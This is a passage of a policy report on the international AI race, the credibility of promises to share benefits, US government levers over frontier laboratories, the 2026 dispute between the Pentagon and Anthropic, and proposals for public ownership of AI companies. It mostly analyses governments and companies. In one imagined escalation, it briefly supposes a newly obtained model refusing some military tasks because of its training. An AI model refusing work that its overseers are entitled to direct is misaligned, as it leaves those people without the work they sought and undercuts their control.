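In this model, a promise to share benefits would lower enmity, e. If a losing team expects to receive half the value of winning, its enmity is 0.5 instead of 1. Armstrong and colleagues recommend similar measures, including sharing technology, agreeing on common aims and merging rival projects. But enmity is a fixed input to their model, so the model can't be used to predict whether a losing team would believe such a promise. The model also assumes that all teams feel the same enmity, whereas a promise by one laboratory might reduce its rivals' enmity without changing its own.

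Merging projects usually reduces risk because more teams usually mean more risk. But more teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more for winning than cutting corners does. Then only weak teams take risks, and the more teams there are, the less likely it is that a weak one will win.

In the model, the race is safest when nobody knows how capable the teams are. In the example with two teams at full enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 75% to 83% if both know each other's capability. Verifying promises could therefore add risk, because inspections that reassure a rival about a project's intentions could also reveal that the race is close.

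Teams in this model cannot choose to stop. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), two states choose whether to pause or race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe would be severe enough, both states pause whatever the other does. If it would be less severe, each pauses only if it trusts the other, and when fear of losing outweighs fear of catastrophe, both race. Both are most likely to race when they are nearly level. In some cases, the leader pauses and the state behind sees a chance to overtake it.

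Roussel and colleagues find that a mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller. Their measure of that advantage accounts for benefits that spill over to the loser, so a credible promise to share should help. But the measure also reflects hostility between the states and how quickly a win would become a military advantage, and sharing profits would do little to change either.

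### How much trust a rival needs

This example and its numbers are invented for this report. A leading project offers a rival state a share, s, of a prize worth V if the state stays out of the race. The state puts the probability that the leader will keep its promise at q. If the leader proves hostile and breaks the promise, the state suffers harm, such as military or economic coercion, worth D.

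The state could race instead, at a cost of c, with a probability w of winning the whole prize. If it loses, it gets no share and still faces a hostile leader with probability 1 − q. It will stay out if:

q(sV) − (1 − q)D ≥ wV − (1 − w)(1 − q)D − c

The left side is the expected value of staying out and the right side that of racing. Rearranging gives the lowest level of trust at which the state stays out:

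q = (w(V + D) − c) / (sV + wD)

Let the prize be worth 100, the harm 50 and the cost of racing 5, and give the rival a 20% chance of winning. The top of the fraction is then 25. If the leader offers a 20% share, the bottom is 30, and the rival must be at least 83% sure that the leader will keep its word. An offer of 40% raises the bottom to 50 and lowers the threshold to 50%. The answer depends heavily on the rival's chance of winning:

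| Rival's chance of winning | Trust needed to accept a 20% share | Trust needed to accept a 40% share |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | None |
| 10% | 40% | 22% |
| 20% | 83% | 50% |
| 30% | No level is enough | 73% |
| 50% | No level is enough | No level is enough |

On these numbers, a promised share of 20% can change a state's decision only if its chance of winning is between about 3% and 25%. Weaker states would stay out anyway because racing costs more than they could expect to gain, and stronger ones would race even if they trusted the leader completely. Most countries are probably in the weaker group, given the cost of frontier AI. China might well be in the stronger one, so a promise to share benefits with humanity may have little effect on the rival that the United States worries about most.

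Raising the cost of racing can have the same effect as a more generous offer. If that cost, c, rises from 5 to 15, the trust a rival needs to accept a 20% share falls from 83% to 50%, the same drop as when the leader doubles the share. American controls on chip exports raise the cost for China. An observer who saw a rival stop racing might therefore credit the leader's promise when the controls were responsible. The controls could also make the rival trust the leader less, and so make it more likely to keep racing.

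The argument from abundance also fits into the formula. If a fifth of the prize is worth half as much to the rival as the whole, the offer is worth 50 to it, and the trust it needs falls to 42%. But the promised share should count only what the state would not get otherwise. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) point out in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that market forces might spread AI's benefits without special effort, and that people in most countries can already use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. A government has little reason to abandon its own project in return for access to products that a company would have sold abroad anyway.

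### What a share cannot buy

The formula ignores accidents. If racing added a 10% chance of a disaster in which the rival lost 100, that would deter the rival about as much as adding 10 to its cost of racing. A state that takes the danger seriously should therefore accept a smaller share or a less trustworthy leader. A state that dismisses the danger, or thinks only its competitors are careless, does not have this reason to do so.

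The formula also omits the fear of domination. It counts harm only if the leader breaks its promise, but a state could receive its full share and still depend on a foreign project for its economy and defence. Its government might consider that dependence intolerable however much money it received each year.

In the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, people act as governments and AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that strong safety efforts often failed near the end of a game because states that were behind started a conflict to stop an adversary from locking in its power and values. Over the years, the British and US-based researchers who ran the games became more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. Players do not have to live through the wars they start, so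 they may take more risks than real leaders. Still, the games suggest that states that lose the race can care more about a guarantee of independence than about a share of the benefits.

Sharing benefits is different from sharing power. The leader can offer other governments money or supervised access to a model and stay in control, but it gives up some control if it offers votes over what the project builds or a copy of the model that it cannot switch off. A serious rival is likely to demand a share of power, which the leader has most reason to refuse.

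Benefit sharing can even increase the fear of domination. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use it to pressure weaker ones into adopting policies against their interests. A country that relied on a donated AI system to run its hospitals and tax offices would find it hard to resist a donor that threatened to withdraw it.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests that a coalition of neutral countries with its own advanced AI could be a partial remedy. States that fell behind in a race could then turn to the coalition for help, so the winner would have less power over them. The paper presents this proposal as speculative, and leading states might see a coalition strong enough to reassure the others as another competitor.

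### Why rivals discount what laboratories say

Game theorists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that have no direct consequences for the sender and don't commit it to anything. Such messages can be informative when the sender and listener want similar things, as when two friends who hope to meet tell each other where they are going, but rivals often have a reason to lie. A laboratory would promise to benefit humanity whether it intended to share AGI with the world or to dominate the world with it, because the promise attracts staff and calms regulators.

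A costly signal is an action that a sincere sender would be willing to take but an insincere one would usually avoid. The political scientist James Fearon distinguished between sinking costs, which means giving something up immediately, and tying hands, which means arranging to lose something later if one breaks one's word. A project would sink costs by giving a rival valuable chips today, and would tie its hands by depositing money that it would lose if it refused to share.

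In the same example, suppose a rival thinks that half of all leading projects are sincere. If every project makes the same promise, hearing it leaves the rival 50% confident that the project is sincere, which is too low for it to accept a 20% share. Now suppose that every sincere project would send a costly signal, but only one in five insincere projects would. A rival that saw the signal could be 83% confident that the project was sincere, which is just enough for it to accept.

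Even a project that sincerely intends to share its benefits can frighten its rivals. International relations scholars call this problem the security dilemma. A state's efforts to make itself safer can make others feel less safe, and they respond in ways that leave everyone worse off. Foreign intelligence agencies can count a laboratory's data centres more easily than they can assess its motives, and a laboratory that wants a lead so that it can share AGI responsibly needs much the same chips, data centres and secrecy as one that wants a lead for conquest.

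How much a promise could achieve depends on the kind of dilemma the states face. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so reassurance changes nothing unless it comes with rewards or penalties. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the race to superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, in which the United States and China would both prefer mutual restraint but each will race if it expects the other to. Restraint and racing are then both stable outcomes, and a believable signal could move the two countries from racing to restraint. That conclusion depends on both governments thinking that a race would be disastrous even for the winner. Roussel and colleagues' results suggest that, if they do not, neither of two nearly equal states would want to stop racing.

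Washington faces the same problem in reading Beijing's intentions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence before the United States. This could be real restraint, but a state racing in secret would also avoid announcing it.

### Ways to make a promise credible

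A leading project or its host state could use several methods to persuade others that it will share the benefits. These methods differ in what the leader would lose by breaking its promise.

| Device | Why others might believe it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Public charter | Breaking it would damage the project's reputation | The project can rewrite it, and foreign governments cannot enforce it |
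| Treaty | The host state itself makes the commitment | A later government can withdraw, and no court can compel a dominant power |
| Inspections | Partners would learn of a breach early | Inspectors can report a breach but not stop it, and may reveal how close the race is |
| Limits built into chips | Some breaches would become technically difficult | Partners must trust the chips, and the leader might make others without limits |
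| Payment in advance | The recipient keeps the money or equipment whatever happens | The recipient could use it to race |
| Deposit with a third party | The leader loses the deposit if it breaks its word | The prize may be worth far more than the deposit |
| Sharing in stages | Each side risks only a little at a time | The leader can stop before the last and most valuable stage |
| Votes or shares for outsiders | Partners gain a say, or a legal claim on profits | The host state can override them through law or force |

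A company's promise is especially hard for foreign governments to rely on because the company cannot bind its host state. The restriction on Anthropic's Fable 5 showed that a developer may not have the final say over who can use its model. Even a sincere laboratory with a flawless record could fail to deliver if the US government ordered it not to export. Selling shares to investors worldwide, or giving member states votes weighted by their contributions, would not solve this problem while the computers and staff stayed in one country.

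Several proposals tie benefits to safety rules. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that sharing technology could persuade states behind the frontier to sign a treaty. It also describes a plan by Trager and colleagues for an international body that would certify countries' compliance with safety standards. Certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. These arrangements let leading states punish recipients that break the rules. Recipients have much less power to punish a leading state that stops sharing, which is the breach they have most reason to fear.

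*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that a state might suddenly abandon an agreement that rests only on verification. If other states considered this plausible, the agreement would become unstable and dangerous. Limits built into chips could make a sudden breakout harder, but they would be better at restricting what a state can build than at making it hand over money or technology.

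The most serious problem is timing. Treaties, deposits and reputations work as long as the leader has something to lose. If superintelligence made one state immune to sanctions and attack, that state could break any of these agreements with few consequences, and others would have to decide whether to trust it before they knew how it would behave. This may be why Barnett and Scher list benefit sharing only as a soft commitment and judge that hard commitments are probably technically infeasible. Advance payments and stakes in the project avoid part of the problem because recipients get something before the leader becomes so powerful. But a leader would probably give away much less up front than it could promise for later.

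### What surveys and experiments have found

The closest experiment to a test of universal framing comes from Zhang and Dafoe's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019). They told American respondents that analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning, then randomly assigned them to read one of three short articles or none. One article urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China. Another quoted Elon Musk on the risk that a race could lead to catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

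Only Musk's warning had a clear effect. It led to a 27% drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI, though it is unclear from the write-up whether this means percentage points or a proportion. The appeal to common humanity and the nationalist article had little effect. Because the articles quoted different people, the result may partly reflect what respondents thought of Musk and Hawking. None of the articles promised anyone a share of AI's benefits, so the experiment did not test whether such an offer might make the appeal to common humanity persuasive.

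The survey had 2,000 respondents across all four groups. Its *Additional data analysis results* show that respondents trusted nonprofits, with OpenAI as the example, to develop AI in the public interest no more than they trusted technology companies. Both scored 1.44 on average, while the US military scored 1.56. Nonprofit status gave OpenAI no obvious advantage, though it was much less famous then, so the comparison is weak evidence of its reputation today.

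*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg 2026) reports a much larger experiment, conducted in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person saw pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. This design, called a conjoint experiment, measures how much each feature influences people's choices.

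Safety had the largest effect: people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put it ahead of innovation. The preference for international rules was about a quarter as large. It appeared in five of the countries, but respondents in China preferred national rules and those in the United States had no clear preference. Support for international rules was therefore weakest in the two countries whose participation matters most. Lundgren and Tallberg asked about regulation, so their results do not show how people would respond to a project that promised to serve everyone.

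The evidence that framing can change opinions about AI policy is better in other areas. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans in which positive messages about AI's environmental effects reduced support for regulation and increased support for subsidies. A laboratory might hope for a similar response when it advertises benefits to the public. But people may be easier to persuade about electricity use than about a geopolitical rival.

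Ordinary polls show how much wording matters. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 people. On a scale from 0 to 10, 72% rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or higher, and 37% gave it a 10. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, who chose from a set of verbal answers instead. In that survey, 43% considered American leadership extremely or very important, and another 34% considered it somewhat important. Only 7% expected AI to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, while 51% expected AI to widen it, so few Americans seem to think the benefits will reach everyone by default.

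Support for leadership in AI looks weaker when pollsters present it as a trade-off with stricter rules. According to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most American voters in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. In a March 2025 poll of 2,299 registered voters, a majority also preferred stricter rules at home even if American companies became less competitive. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports that a survey for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative workers' organisations, also found guardrails more popular than leading China. The coalition campaigns for such guardrails, so its poll deserves less weight.

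These findings are compatible if many people want the United States to lead and also want it to be careful. Zhang and Dafoe similarly found that people's support for military investment was almost unrelated to their support for cooperation with China. In a summer 2025 survey of 1,202 American adults, the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland found that majorities in both parties favoured a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons.

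None of these studies varied whom a frontier project claimed to benefit and then measured how a government responded. Public opinion may not predict that response, because officials who decide on chips or military AI have information and incentives that survey respondents lack. The idea of a race with China seems to have reached policy mainly through elites. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how senior Biden administration officials grew concerned about AGI after ChatGPT appeared. The belief that whoever reached AGI first would gain lasting dominance became popular in policy circles, and US strategy came to focus on restricting China's access to chips.

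Politicians also invoke the race in domestic debates over regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who argued in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", without European-style regulation. But most voters in the March 2025 poll had said that stricter rules were worth some loss of competitiveness. That July, the White House's AI Action Plan called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

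## How national-security claims bring a laboratory under government control

A government that wants technological dominance but relies on private companies to build the technology has to make sure those companies do what it needs. Officials usually start by claiming that a model is either vital to the country or too dangerous for its owner to control alone. Either claim gives the government grounds to demand a say in what happens to the model, but it needs a contract or a law to gain control.

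Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to give way at a meeting on 24 February 2026. He said that if it did not, he would exclude it as a risk to national security, or might instead compel it to supply Claude as essential to national security.

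### The main American levers

Contracts are the mildest means by which a government can control a laboratory. A government department can refuse to buy from a company that rejects its terms, and in January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Department of War contract for AI services. Under that language, the law rather than the supplier would limit how the department uses AI. A company that dislikes such terms can leave, as Google did in 2018 when it declined to renew its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) treats the Anthropic dispute as a return to the tensions of that period.

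The Defense Production Act goes further, because it lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other orders. Congress passed it during the Korean War with heavy industry in mind, and later presidents used it to build up aluminium and titanium production and to redirect medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. President Biden's 2023 reporting requirement for powerful models also relied on the act. It is less clear whether the act could force a company to retrain a model. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former technical worker at a frontier laboratory, doubts that existing law lets the government order a product that does not yet exist, and adds that officials could not specify precisely how a retrained model should behave.

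A supply-chain risk designation lets officials exclude a supplier whose products might compromise government systems. Hegseth used two statutes against Anthropic. The older one, section 3252, dates from 2010 and concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national-security system. Pentagon instructions from 2012 described the likely culprits as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". Before using section 3252, the secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader because it covers manipulation by "any person". An excluded company has 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to review the decision (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply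 Chain Risk Determination*). The government can use either statute to pressure a company with the loss of business, but neither lets it run the company.

Export controls let the Commerce Department restrict what leaves the United States, and sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee in California can count as an export. A developer that cannot quickly separate its foreign users and staff from its American ones may therefore have to take a controlled model offline for everyone. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary rules for challenging federal agencies in court, so a company has fewer ways to resist them than to resist a supply-chain designation.

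Security clearances give the government control more slowly. A laboratory cannot do classified work until the government has cleared its facilities and staff, which took 18 months for Anthropic. The government then has leverage over the company, which could lose its clearances. Clearances also divide a workforce into people who may discuss a project and people who may not, and jhallard expects this to slow research.

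The last main lever is access to models before their release, which gives officials time to ask for changes or a delay. The American scheme is voluntary, but in a policy agenda of 3 June, OpenAI (2026) asked Congress to make some testing compulsory by requiring the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the main federal body for frontier AI safety, to evaluate the most capable models. The agenda opens with OpenAI's mission to benefit all of humanity and describes frontier safety as a matter of national security.

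### The full range of levers, and the case against seizure

Researchers who expect soft nationalization have drawn up a much longer list. It has thirteen groups of levers, each running from mild to severe.

| Area of control | A mild version | A severe version |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Reports on operations and incidents | Officials permanently based in the laboratory |
| Management | Government advisers | Directors and executives whom the government chooses |
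| Joint work | Single contracts | Merging teams into a federal agency |
| Development | Reports on large training runs | A ban on runs above a certain size |
| Customers | Disclosure of major customers | The government as sole distributor |
| Uses | Reports of misuse | Government decisions on every use |
| Computing power | A register of chips and data centres | Public ownership of computing clusters |
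| Personnel | Security clearances | Government allocation of key researchers |
| Research | Classification of some findings | Public ownership of intellectual property |
| Cybersecurity | Reports of breaches | Compulsory practices and outside audits |
| Containment | Isolated test environments | A federal off switch |
| Shareholding | A minority stake | Purchase of the whole company |
| Profits | Special taxes | Caps on investors' returns |

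On this view, Washington will combine milder measures as new threats appear and will seize a laboratory only as a last resort. American officials tend to credit private competition for the country's lead in AI, and nationalization would end that competition. It would also be hard to carry out, because some laboratories belong to companies worth more than $1 trillion each, whose other businesses depend on the laboratories, and shareholders would fight it in court and in Congress. Above all, seizure would probably be unnecessary, because the milder measures could together meet the government's security needs. If a rival power were hiring away American researchers, for example, the government could restrict their travel and station officials in the laboratories without taking ownership.

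These reasons are persuasive as long as officials see AI as one important technology among several. A government that believed superintelligence was close and feared losing control of it might accept a legal battle and a stock-market crash. The prediction therefore depends on how alarmed officials become, which is much harder to forecast than the law.

jhallard assumes that a sufficiently determined government would find a legal way to take control, but doubts that it would get what it wanted. In an imagined escalation, officials first obtain an existing model on their own terms, and it falls behind its competitors within months. They then obtain the newest model, find that it refuses some military tasks because of its training, and force the company to retrain it. A few senior researchers resign. Investors start to worry about political risk, the company struggles to pay for the computing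 power it has ordered, and the government rescues it in return for seats on the board. By then the best models come from somewhere else.

Tighter government control could slow a laboratory if staff left in response, and a few hundred people at the leading laboratories plausibly have enough money and conviction to do so. This would defeat the government's purpose only if it wanted the best available AI. A government that mainly wanted to stop others from using a dangerous model could accept a slower laboratory.

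All thirteen groups of levers tie a laboratory more closely to the state. In the largest confrontation so far, the US government threatened to do this to a company, but then distanced itself from the company.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, and their relations with the company were good until late 2025. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Department of War knew about those bans when it cleared the company for Top Secret work and when it gave it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

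That autumn the Department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" before it deployed Claude on GenAI.mil, a military AI platform. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough to wage lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do with information about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the bans.

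In the February meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. Amodei publicly refused the ultimatum on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. Hegseth then announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it, even work unrelated to defence, and formalised the designation on 3 March.

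Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote the official justification, a four-page memorandum, after these announcements. He argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation and that the company had grown more hostile in the press. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questioning of a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) notes that media reports in the court record linked this episode to the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. On 4 March, two days after calling the company an unacceptable threat, Michael emailed Amodei about a revised contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

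The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began to drop Claude within days. More than 100 corporate customers also contacted Anthropic with their worries, although the designation legally covered only some government purchases. The company estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

### Two courts, two rulings

Anthropic went to two courts on 9 March because the two statutes have separate routes of appeal. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the company's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising them, and had given it no fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the designation did not meet the requirements of section 3252.

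By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, one whose inner workings people cannot fully inspect. It had also not rebutted evidence that Anthropic could not access or shut down Claude once the military had a copy. Lin thought Hegseth's two threats were inconsistent, because a company essential to national security could hardly be a saboteur. The Department remained free to choose another supplier.

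In April the D.C. Circuit, which was reviewing the designation under the 2018 act, refused to suspend it while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges were reluctant to supervise how the Department obtained AI "during an active military conflict". At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government could simply stop buying a product that did not meet its needs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

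On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that a supplier could be a risk under the 2018 act without any bad motive. He wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny). Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the military cannot keep using an old version indefinitely.

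The majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but held that they made no difference. This reasoning could affect any laboratory that promises to serve humanity. Such a mission might explain why a company limits the use of its product, but it is no defence if the government treats those limits as a danger.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the act as covering deliberate subversion and deception, not a contractor's open enforcement of its own terms, and warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology industry association that had supported Anthropic in court, raised a similar concern about contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

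On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. The court had not decided by mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Anthropic remains shut out of the Department's supply chain under the 2018 act, while Lin's ruling protects it from the wider ban and the boycott. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal against Lin's ruling.

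### The June order and the withdrawn models

The government kept dealing with Anthropic while it fought the company in court. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before it made its Mythos model available to outsiders. On 7 April it announced that it would deploy the model for defensive cybersecurity. Ten days later Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials, and news outlets reported around that time that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Mythos.

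In June 2026 the administration turned to public model releases. An executive order called for the voluntary pre-release scheme and said that it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, including Fable 5, and the company could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

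Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. That seems right, because a developer will hesitate to decline a voluntary scheme if another department can take its product off the market. Outsiders cannot tell what a model has to do to cause a delay, because the administration was still refusing to release information about the scheme in early November, according to The Information. Foreign customers, who had no say in this, learned that Washington could interrupt a service they relied on.

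Timing may explain why Anthropic received an order and OpenAI a request. Officials can ask a company to limit a model that it has not yet released, but they may need legal force to remove one that customers are already using. The difference might also mean that the government favoured OpenAI. In both cases the government intervened over a company's newest and most capable models, so capability seems to explain why it acted, though the company's relations with officials may have influenced how.

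### Why Anthropic and not OpenAI

Anthropic's limits on military use are the most direct explanation for its exclusion. Hegseth's ultimatum concerned those limits, and the D.C. Circuit concluded that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. But Anthropic had imposed the same two limits for two years, during which officials praised Claude and cleared the company for classified work. The Pentagon stopped tolerating them only after it adopted its "any lawful use" policy.

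Political relations help explain why the punishment was so severe. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", Hegseth promised to replace it with a "more patriotic service", and Michael's memorandum cited its conduct in the press. In a leaked message to staff, Amodei blamed the company's failure to support Trump, its support for AI regulation and its refusal to abandon its limits. He had a stake in the dispute, and the message appeared too late to have influenced the designation. Still, the department did not need to stop contractors from using Claude for unrelated work if it only wanted a different supplier.

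The two courts disagreed about whether Anthropic's speech had caused the government's actions, but both could be largely right because they were reviewing different measures. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing an exclusion from the Department's supply chain, which the refused contract term could explain by itself. Judge Lin was also reviewing a government-wide ban and a boycott by contractors, which looked much more like punishment for a public quarrel.

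Anthropic's warnings of catastrophe are the least supported explanation for the government's action against it. The company had been giving such warnings for years before the dispute, including when it won the 2025 agreement, and the government's lawyers pointed out that officials acted only after the company refused to change its terms. OpenAI kept its Pentagon business even though it warns that advanced models could create biological, chemical and nuclear risks and wants compulsory federal tests. However, Hegseth mocked "utopian idealism" about responsible AI in his January memorandum, so Anthropic's reputation for caution may have added to the hostility.

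### Whether the promise to humanity mattered

Both companies promise to benefit humanity, so that promise cannot by itself explain why the government treated them differently. It may have had an indirect effect through Anthropic's own decisions. Anthropic told the court that dropping its limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". If that was sincere, the mission contributed to Anthropic's refusal, which led to the designation. OpenAI reached an agreement despite its similar mission, so the effect depends on what a company thinks its mission forbids.

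The officials' attacks also touched indirectly on whom Anthropic serves. Hegseth accused the company of putting "Silicon Valley ideology above American lives" and mocked its association with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. These remarks imply that a company serving anyone other than Americans is a questionable partner for the US military. But officials made them only after the contract dispute had begun, and neither court treated Anthropic's mission to benefit humanity as a reason for the government's actions.

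Anthropic seems to have noticed how its loyalties might look. In a statement to Axios after the August ruling, it described working with the government "so all Americans benefit from this technology". This is compatible with a promise to humanity, but an American official would find "all Americans" easier to accept as the beneficiary.

### Whether warnings invite a takeover

David Sacks, the venture capitalist whom Trump appointed as his AI adviser, has argued that laboratories invite nationalization when they talk of catastrophe. The reasoning is that governments do not let companies own nuclear weapons, so a company that describes its product as similarly dangerous gives the government a reason to take it over. A laboratory that described its models as ordinary software might stay independent for longer.

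The usual reply is that a model has the same capabilities however its developer describes it. Intelligence agencies would want a model that could find weaknesses in computer networks even if it were advertised as a programming assistant. Mythos supports this reply. Agencies began using it within two months of the president's order to stop using Anthropic's products, which suggests that its capabilities mattered more to them than official hostility to the company. Anthropic's briefings probably brought Mythos to their attention sooner, but such a model would have been hard to hide for long. Secrecy could also make the government's eventual response harsher, since officials who learned late of a major advance would have less time to consider milder measures.

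Sacks's argument works better as an account of how officials justify their actions. In his memorandum, Michael warned of black boxes, hidden biases and models whose behaviour drifts, all of which AI safety researchers have discussed for years. The government later admitted that Claude was no worse in these respects than its competitors, so the warnings applied to them too. But the warnings gave officials a respectable reason to act against a company they had already fallen out with.

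## How promises of public benefit become demands for public ownership

If an AI company promises that its technology will benefit everyone, politicians can demand a share of the company for the public without making a security argument. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont told the Senate on 1 June 2026 that AI was built on "the collective knowledge of humanity" and that its wealth "must benefit humanity", Thomson Reuters reported. He wanted the American public to own half of each of the largest AI companies.

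### Why the public might have a claim

The senator argues that millions of people helped create whatever AI models earn, because developers train the models on books, songs, photographs and conversations those people produced. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) relies instead on the companies' own forecasts, and argues that executives who predict their products will devastate livelihoods "can hardly turn around and complain" about partial nationalization.

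Neither argument depends on a company's mission. Senator Sanders's plan covers xAI, which names no beneficiary, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. Enormous valuations and the fear of job losses would probably have produced a demand for public ownership even if no laboratory had named humanity as its beneficiary.

A company's promise to benefit humanity makes a demand for public ownership harder to refuse. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2026) argue that the US government should take over both companies if investors abandon them. They describe this as a chance for the companies to return to the purpose their founders announced, if the founders meant it. A company that had promised only profits could ignore that appeal without contradicting itself.

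OpenAI also helped spread the idea of a public stake. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Altman was privately suggesting government ownership to Trump administration officials well before the senator announced his plan. In a policy paper that spring, OpenAI proposed a "public wealth fund" that would give "every citizen" a stake in growth from AI.

### How humanity becomes the American public

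OpenAI's mission names all of humanity as the beneficiary, but its proposed wealth fund would serve "every citizen", which in a proposal to Washington means every American. Senator Bernie Sanders narrowed the beneficiary in the same way. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his office, bases his case on humanity's collective knowledge but offers more than $1,000 a year to "everyone in America".

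A 5% annual payment from a $7 trillion fund is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American. Divided equally among everyone in the world, it would be about $43 per person.

The argument from contribution does not justify limiting shares to Americans, because developers also used the work of Brazilian novelists and Indian programmers. The limit comes from how governments work. The US Treasury can tax companies within its reach, and the senators who write the law depend on American voters. Foreigners cannot vote for those senators, and no US official has the job of asking for a share on their behalf.

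Senator Sanders might reply that he is offering the world something other than money, since he wants Americans to be able to slow AI down and make sure it "benefits humanity", which would make them humanity's trustees. But the commission he proposes would use its votes to block decisions that hurt "the American people". If a product helped American workers and harmed Indian ones, the commission would have no instruction to protect the Indian workers.

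### The proposals of 2026

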